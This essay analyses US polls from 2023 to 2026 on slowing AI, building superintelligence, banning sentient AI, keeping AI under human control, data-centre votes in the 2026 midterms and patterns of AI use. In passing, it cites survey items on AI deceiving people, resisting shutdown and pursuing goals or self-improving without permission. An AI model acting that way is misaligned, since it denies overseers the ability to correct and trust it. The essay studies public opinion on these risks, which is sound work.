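Polls about surprise at AI's pace or support for regulation don't directly measure whether people want development to slow down. In March, 51 per cent of respondents told Quinnipiac that AI was developing faster than they had expected, but people can be surprised by the speed and still be delighted by it. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania, 65 per cent said in February and March that the government had done too little to regulate AI, and 68 per cent said so in June and July, a change small enough to be chance. Many of these people may want a slowdown, but others may want only stricter rules on privacy.

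Quinnipiac's September poll is a better guide to what people want companies to do, because it offered four options. Thirty per cent thought companies should stop developing powerful AI systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47 per cent wanted them to slow down. Another 14 per cent wanted them to keep the current pace and 5 per cent wanted them to go faster, according to El Balad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي* ("86% of Americans support imposing independent safety standards on AI companies"). CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), on a poll from the same month, also reports that Americans want to slow development but not stop it.

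### Whether anyone should build it

The most detailed poll on building advanced AI is *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), which the communications firm Bryson Gillette ran for the Future of Life Institute, the non-profit behind the 2025 statement against superintelligence. The firm surveyed 2,000 American adults online between 29 September and 5 October 2025, with a reported margin of error of 2.2 percentage points.

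Before answering, respondents read descriptions of two kinds of AI. "Superhuman AI" would "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks", which is close to the usual meaning of superintelligence. "Expert-level AI" meant "autonomous AI systems that can independently pursue complex goals" and perform as well as skilled experts across a wide range of tasks. Examples included running a company's strategy for several years and doing research without human guidance.

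The description of expert-level AI combines human-level ability with high autonomy. Respondents had no way to say that they would like a machine as good as a specialist doctor, but only if it waited for instructions. The phrase "independently pursue complex goals" also does not specify who sets the goals. Some respondents probably imagined a machine that carries out a company's plan, and others one that makes its own plans.

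Bryson Gillette then asked how each kind of AI should be developed. The answers offered included never, only after confirming that it could be made safe and controlled, through normal business processes, and as quickly as possible. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports the best-known result, that 64 per cent thought developers should never build superhuman AI, or should not build it until it is proven safe and controllable. The figure for expert-level AI, the closer equivalent of AGI, was 57 per cent, so quoting 64 per cent as opposition to AGI overstates that opposition.

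A year later, Bryson Gillette asked 1,000 registered voters about "superintelligent AI", which it defined as smarter than humans at nearly everything, including research, strategy and persuasion. Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, reports that 58 per cent opposed companies building it and 61 per cent thought humans would keep little or no control over it. The fall from 64 to 58 per cent does not mean that opposition weakened, because the later poll covered voters instead of all adults and asked about companies. Some respondents might oppose a company's superintelligence but accept one built by a government or an international body.

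A poll had already found a majority against superintelligence in September 2023, when YouGov surveyed 1,118 American voters for the AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation. PC Gamer's *63% of surveyed Americans want government legislation to prevent super intelligent AI* reports that 63 per cent agreed that regulation should aim to prevent superintelligence, 16 per cent disagreed and 21 per cent did not know. However, the article also describes the question as one about *delaying* superintelligence, and treats superintelligence and AGI as the same thing. It is therefore unclear from the article whether voters supported a delay or a permanent ban.

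In 2023, 63 per cent of Americans supported a ban on AGI smarter than humans, and 64 per cent supported a global ban on data centres large enough to train such systems, according to *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*, a report by the Sentience Institute. The institute began the AIMS (Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience) series of surveys in 2021.

People are much friendlier towards AI in general. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports a University of Wisconsin-Madison survey of 2,519 adults that began in October 2025, within days of the Future of Life Institute's poll. In the survey, 26.5 per cent agreed that it was wrong to create AI regardless of its potential benefits, and 49.5 per cent disagreed. Sixty-one per cent supported research involving AI.

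These results are compatible with the Future of Life Institute's, because the Wisconsin team described AI with examples such as self-driving cars and applications that recommend films. Many Americans evidently accept AI of that kind but object to machines smarter than any human. Quoting only one of the surveys could make the public seem either hostile to AI or fairly relaxed about it.

### How merging answers changes the headline

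The 64 and 57 per cent in the Future of Life Institute's poll each combine two answers. Separating them gives a different impression:

| Answer | Expert-level AI | Superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|
| Never develop it | 17% | 30% |
| Develop it only once it is proven safe and controllable | 40% | 34% |
| Answers that Bryson Gillette classed as ambiguous | 22% | 16% |
| Develop it through normal business processes or as quickly as possible | 17% | 16% |
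| No classified answer | 4% | 4% |

On expert-level AI, the 40 per cent who answered "only once it is proven safe" can be counted with either side. Adding them to the 17 per cent who answered "never" gives 57 per cent, so a newspaper could report that most Americans oppose developing it under present conditions. Adding them to the 17 per cent who favoured development also gives 57 per cent, so another newspaper could report, just as accurately, that most Americans would accept it if it were safe.

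The 40 per cent who gave the conditional answer are counted in both majorities. For superhuman AI, the same two totals are 64 and 50 per cent. Opposition is therefore stronger, but fewer than a third of respondents would rule it out for good.

How far the conditional answer amounts to opposition depends on what people would accept as proof of safety. It in effect means "never" for someone who thinks no one could ever prove such a machine safe, but only a delay for someone who imagines a test like a clinical trial. About three-quarters of respondents supported regulating AI "like pharmaceuticals", with extensive testing before release. Since regulators do approve new drugs, this suggests that many had something like a trial in mind.

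Separating answers can also mislead. The Future of Life Institute writes that only 5 per cent support "the status quo of fast, unregulated development", but this counts only people who chose "as quickly as possible". Someone who is content with how companies work now might well choose "normal business processes" instead. Counting both groups raises support to 17 per cent for expert-level AI and 16 per cent for superhuman AI, still a small minority but more than three times the institute's figure. Bryson Gillette's summary puts support for expert-level AI at "just under 1-in-10", which does not match the 17 per cent in its detailed results.

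### How firm the answers are

The choices a pollster offers can greatly change the result. Fox News asked voters to choose between careful development to manage risks and rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China, and about eight in ten chose the careful approach. In September 2026 the research firm Public First asked 2,064 adults whether to pause or continue AI development. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that 48 per cent wanted a pause, 31 per cent wanted to continue and 22 per cent did not know. Quinnipiac's poll later that month also offered the option of slowing down, and only 30 per cent chose to stop.

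Each poll found more support for caution than for carrying on as before, but the share who want a halt is much less certain, because some people who choose a pause when the only alternative is continuing at full speed would probably accept slower progress.

Leading phrases also raise support. In May 2025, 77 per cent of Americans wanted companies to "take AI creation slowly and get it right the first time". The phrase ties going slowly to getting it right, which hardly anyone opposes. AURN News reported the result under the headline *Most Americans Say AI Is Advancing Too Quickly* (2025), but a person could agree with the phrase and still think companies were already being careful enough.

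Many people also tend to agree with whatever statement they hear, which survey researchers call acquiescence. The AIMS researchers tested for this by asking both whether people supported regulation that slows AI development and whether they opposed it. On the first question, 71 per cent supported it, so at most 29 per cent could have opposed it, but on the second, 37 per cent said they did. The wording therefore changed the result by at least 8 percentage points. An effect of that size could erase a majority of 52 per cent, though not one of 71 per cent.

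Bryson Gillette's results also show signs of acquiescence. Among people who work in AI or machine learning, 52 per cent supported unrestricted development, but "heavily regulated development" had the most support of any approach. Since at least 52 per cent supported each, some people must have supported both.

The order of the questions may also have influenced the answers. Bryson Gillette's report presents people's ratings of benefits and risks before their overall position. If respondents answered in that order, they had already judged whether human extinction was a good reason not to build superhuman AI (66 per cent said it was) and whether benefits such as curing diseases were good reasons to build expert-level AI (83 per cent said curing diseases was). This could have shifted their overall positions in either direction. The firm could have measured the effect by asking half the respondents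 for their overall position first.

When a poll uses unfamiliar terms, it is hard to know how much thought people gave their answers. In Verasight's *People worry AI could dominate humans* (2025), only 5 per cent of respondents chose the option to say they were unfamiliar with the topic of AI dominating humans. But people can feel familiar with an idea just because they recognise it from films. In the October 2026 poll, a truck driver from Minnesota cited *The Terminator* when explaining his worries about control.

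Bryson Gillette gave its respondents a quiz on what current AI systems can do, and 72 per cent of high scorers thought developers should never build superhuman AI or should wait until it is proven safe, compared with 49 per cent of low scorers. The quiz partly measured exposure to warnings, however, because it covered AI's ability to deceive people and to resist being shut down, and people who follow news about AI's dangers would do well on those questions. People who called themselves experts, used AI often or worked in technology were more willing to let technology companies take part in decisions about advanced AI.

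Annenberg's two surveys are the best evidence on whether individuals keep their opinions, because 1,241 people answered both. The correlation between their two answers about AI's impact on the country was 0.64, where 1 means everyone kept the same position relative to everyone else. The national average hardly moved, so people who became more hopeful must have roughly balanced those who became less so. Some of these changes are noise, as when someone torn between "equal" and "somewhat negative" picks a different answer each time.

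Polls sponsored by campaign groups find that the public is cautious about AI, and so do polls by Pew and Quinnipiac, which do not campaign on it. Both found large majorities who were worried about AI's pace or wanted more regulation. Quinnipiac found more support for independent safety standards (86 per cent) than the Future of Life Institute found for strong regulation (73 per cent). The wording of sponsored polls is still worth checking. Sponsors have more influence, though, over which questions pollsters ask and which answers appear in the headline than over whether the public appears cautious. The polls on whether to build superintelligence need the most careful reading, because groups that want to restrict it paid for two of the best known.

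### Machines with aims or standing of their own

None of these polls asked directly whether people want a machine that forms its own goals. The AIMS surveys come closest to asking about machines as beings in their own right, but they ask mainly about sentience, the capacity to have experiences such as pleasure or pain. Sentience is different from self-direction, because a machine might suffer while only following instructions, or pursue its own goals without feeling anything.

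Most Americans do not want sentient AI. In the first AIMS survey, of 1,232 people in November and December 2021, 57.7 per cent supported a ban on developing it, according to *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey*. By 2023, 70 per cent supported a global ban. In between, ChatGPT was released and news broke that someone working on Google's language model LaMDA thought it might be self-aware. The Sentience Institute's *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* credits the LaMDA news with alerting the public to the possibility of sentient machines.

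Many of the same people would treat a sentient machine well if it existed. In 2021, 74.9 per cent agreed that sentient AIs deserve respect, and 48.3 per cent would include them in the moral circle, the set of beings whose interests count. If the same people answered the questions about respect and a ban, at least 32.6 per cent supported both (74.9 + 57.7 − 100). These views are consistent, just as a person can oppose breeding a new kind of animal for laboratory work and still think that such animals, once born, should not suffer.

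Fewer people, 38 per cent in the later AIMS surveys, supported legal rights for sentient AI. Respondents had to imagine that the AI was sentient, so this result is not evidence that 38 per cent want rights for today's chatbots.

Support for human control is much broader than support for any particular ban. In the October 2026 poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control. In the Future of Life Institute's poll, 64 per cent said the danger of systems pursuing their goals in harmful ways was a good reason not to develop expert-level AI, and 59 per cent said the same of systems improving themselves without human permission. These answers suggest that most Americans would reject a machine that kept its own aims against people's wishes. It is less clear how they would view a machine that chose its own harmless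 projects and stopped when asked.

More people, though, fear human misuse of AI than loss of control. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 52 per cent said they worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33 per cent said they worried more about autonomous AI agents doing harm. An AI that always obeyed would remove the second danger but could make the first worse.

People are also reluctant to let machines make decisions alone, even when the machine has no goals of its own. Only 22.3 per cent of the Wisconsin respondents thought that generative AI (AI that produces text, images or music) can make the right decisions without human supervision. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 80 per cent said they would not take a job in which an AI program supervised them directly, assigning tasks and schedules. Quinnipiac also found that if an AI tool were proved more accurate than a human at reading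 medical scans, 81 per cent would still want both to read them, 14 per cent would want only the human and 3 per cent only the AI.

In the Wisconsin survey, 65 per cent agreed that generative AI systems should be held responsible for the consequences of their decisions, although only 20 per cent thought such systems could distinguish right from wrong. These answers are hard to reconcile, because we do not normally blame something that cannot make that distinction. Many respondents probably meant that the company behind the system should be liable for the damage, not that the system is a moral agent.

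### AI in the 2026 elections

Elections show whether people care enough about an issue to vote on it. Before the US midterm elections in November 2026, Mousicos suggested that voters' fears about AI could affect which party controlled Congress. AI did become an election issue, but the issue was mostly data centres, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on.

Data centres were a major factor for more than half of voters, though not the most important issue, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). Large majorities nationwide opposed having one built in their community. Voters who expected AI to do more harm than good tended to oppose data centres. Most voters who opposed them backed Democrats, but most Republicans also did not want one nearby.

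The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) points out that local measures on data centres were the closest AI came to being directly on the ballot. Most of the restrictions passed, but they ranged from outright bans to zoning rules, and 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio. Cato opposes a national ban on data centres, so it has a reason to play down the results, but its description of the measures is easy to check.

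Opposition to a data centre is a poor measure of opposition to AGI. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 72 per cent of those who opposed one in their community gave electricity costs as a reason, 64 per cent gave water use and 41 per cent gave noise. The same people might object to a data centre that was not used for AI. In Annenberg's surveys, opposition to new data centres in people's own areas rose from 49 to 61 per cent between early spring and summer 2026, while the share who expected AI to be bad for the country did not change significantly.

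Local opposition could still slow AGI, whatever the opponents' motives, because companies need somewhere to put their chips. But no one in the elections voted directly on whether a company may build superintelligence.

### What people's use of AI reveals

OpenAI reports about 1.2 billion weekly users, roughly one person in seven worldwide. If people's actions reveal what they want, this looks like strong support for AI. According to NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026), the share of US adults who use AI daily in their personal lives rose from 14 to 21 per cent between April and November 2025, and the share who never do fell from 51 to 38 per cent. Daily use at work rose from 15 to 23 per cent.

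Americans' opinion of AI became more negative as their use of it grew. Quinnipiac found that the share who had used AI to research a topic rose from 37 to 51 per cent between April 2025 and March 2026. Over the same period, the share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44 to 55 per cent. Only 21 per cent said they could trust AI's information most or almost all of the time.

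Even heavy users are divided. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's summer survey, 29 per cent of people who had used AI many times or almost every day in the past month expected it to be good for the country over the next ten years, and 29 per cent expected it to be bad. Sixty-three per cent thought the government had done too little to regulate it. In the Center's spring survey, 43 per cent of even the most optimistic people said the same.

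This is less contradictory than it seems, because users can face the same dilemma as AI companies that would rather slow down together but race anyway. A student whose classmates all use a chatbot may feel she has to use one too, though she would prefer that none of them did. Some employees use AI because their employer expects it.

Using a chatbot is even weaker evidence of wanting AGI. People's choices show only what they prefer among the options they had. A user who asks a chatbot to explain a tax form has chosen it over reading the instructions or paying an accountant, but she has not chosen whether AGI should exist. Her subscription may help pay for AGI research, but that doesn't mean she subscribes in order to fund it.

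People's use of chatbots also gives no sign that they want self-directed AI. The most common uses are searching for information and working, according to the Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). For both, a good product does what the user asked.

Agents are a harder case because people do give them more freedom. Users of Claude Code, for example, can turn off its requests for approval. But someone who does this still chooses the goal, and wants more delegated autonomy so that the agent can finish her task with fewer interruptions.

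Companionship is the one common use of AI in which people might prefer a machine with its own wishes. A friend who never wants anything would seem strange, so some users may prefer a companion that seems to have moods, plans and opinions. About one American adult in ten uses chatbots for emotional support, according to Pew, and 5 per cent told Quinnipiac that they had used AI for companionship. Even these users may want only the appearance of independence. It would be clear evidence that they wanted real independence if they kept a companion that sometimes refused to talk because it wanted to do something else, when they could easily have switched to one that never refused.
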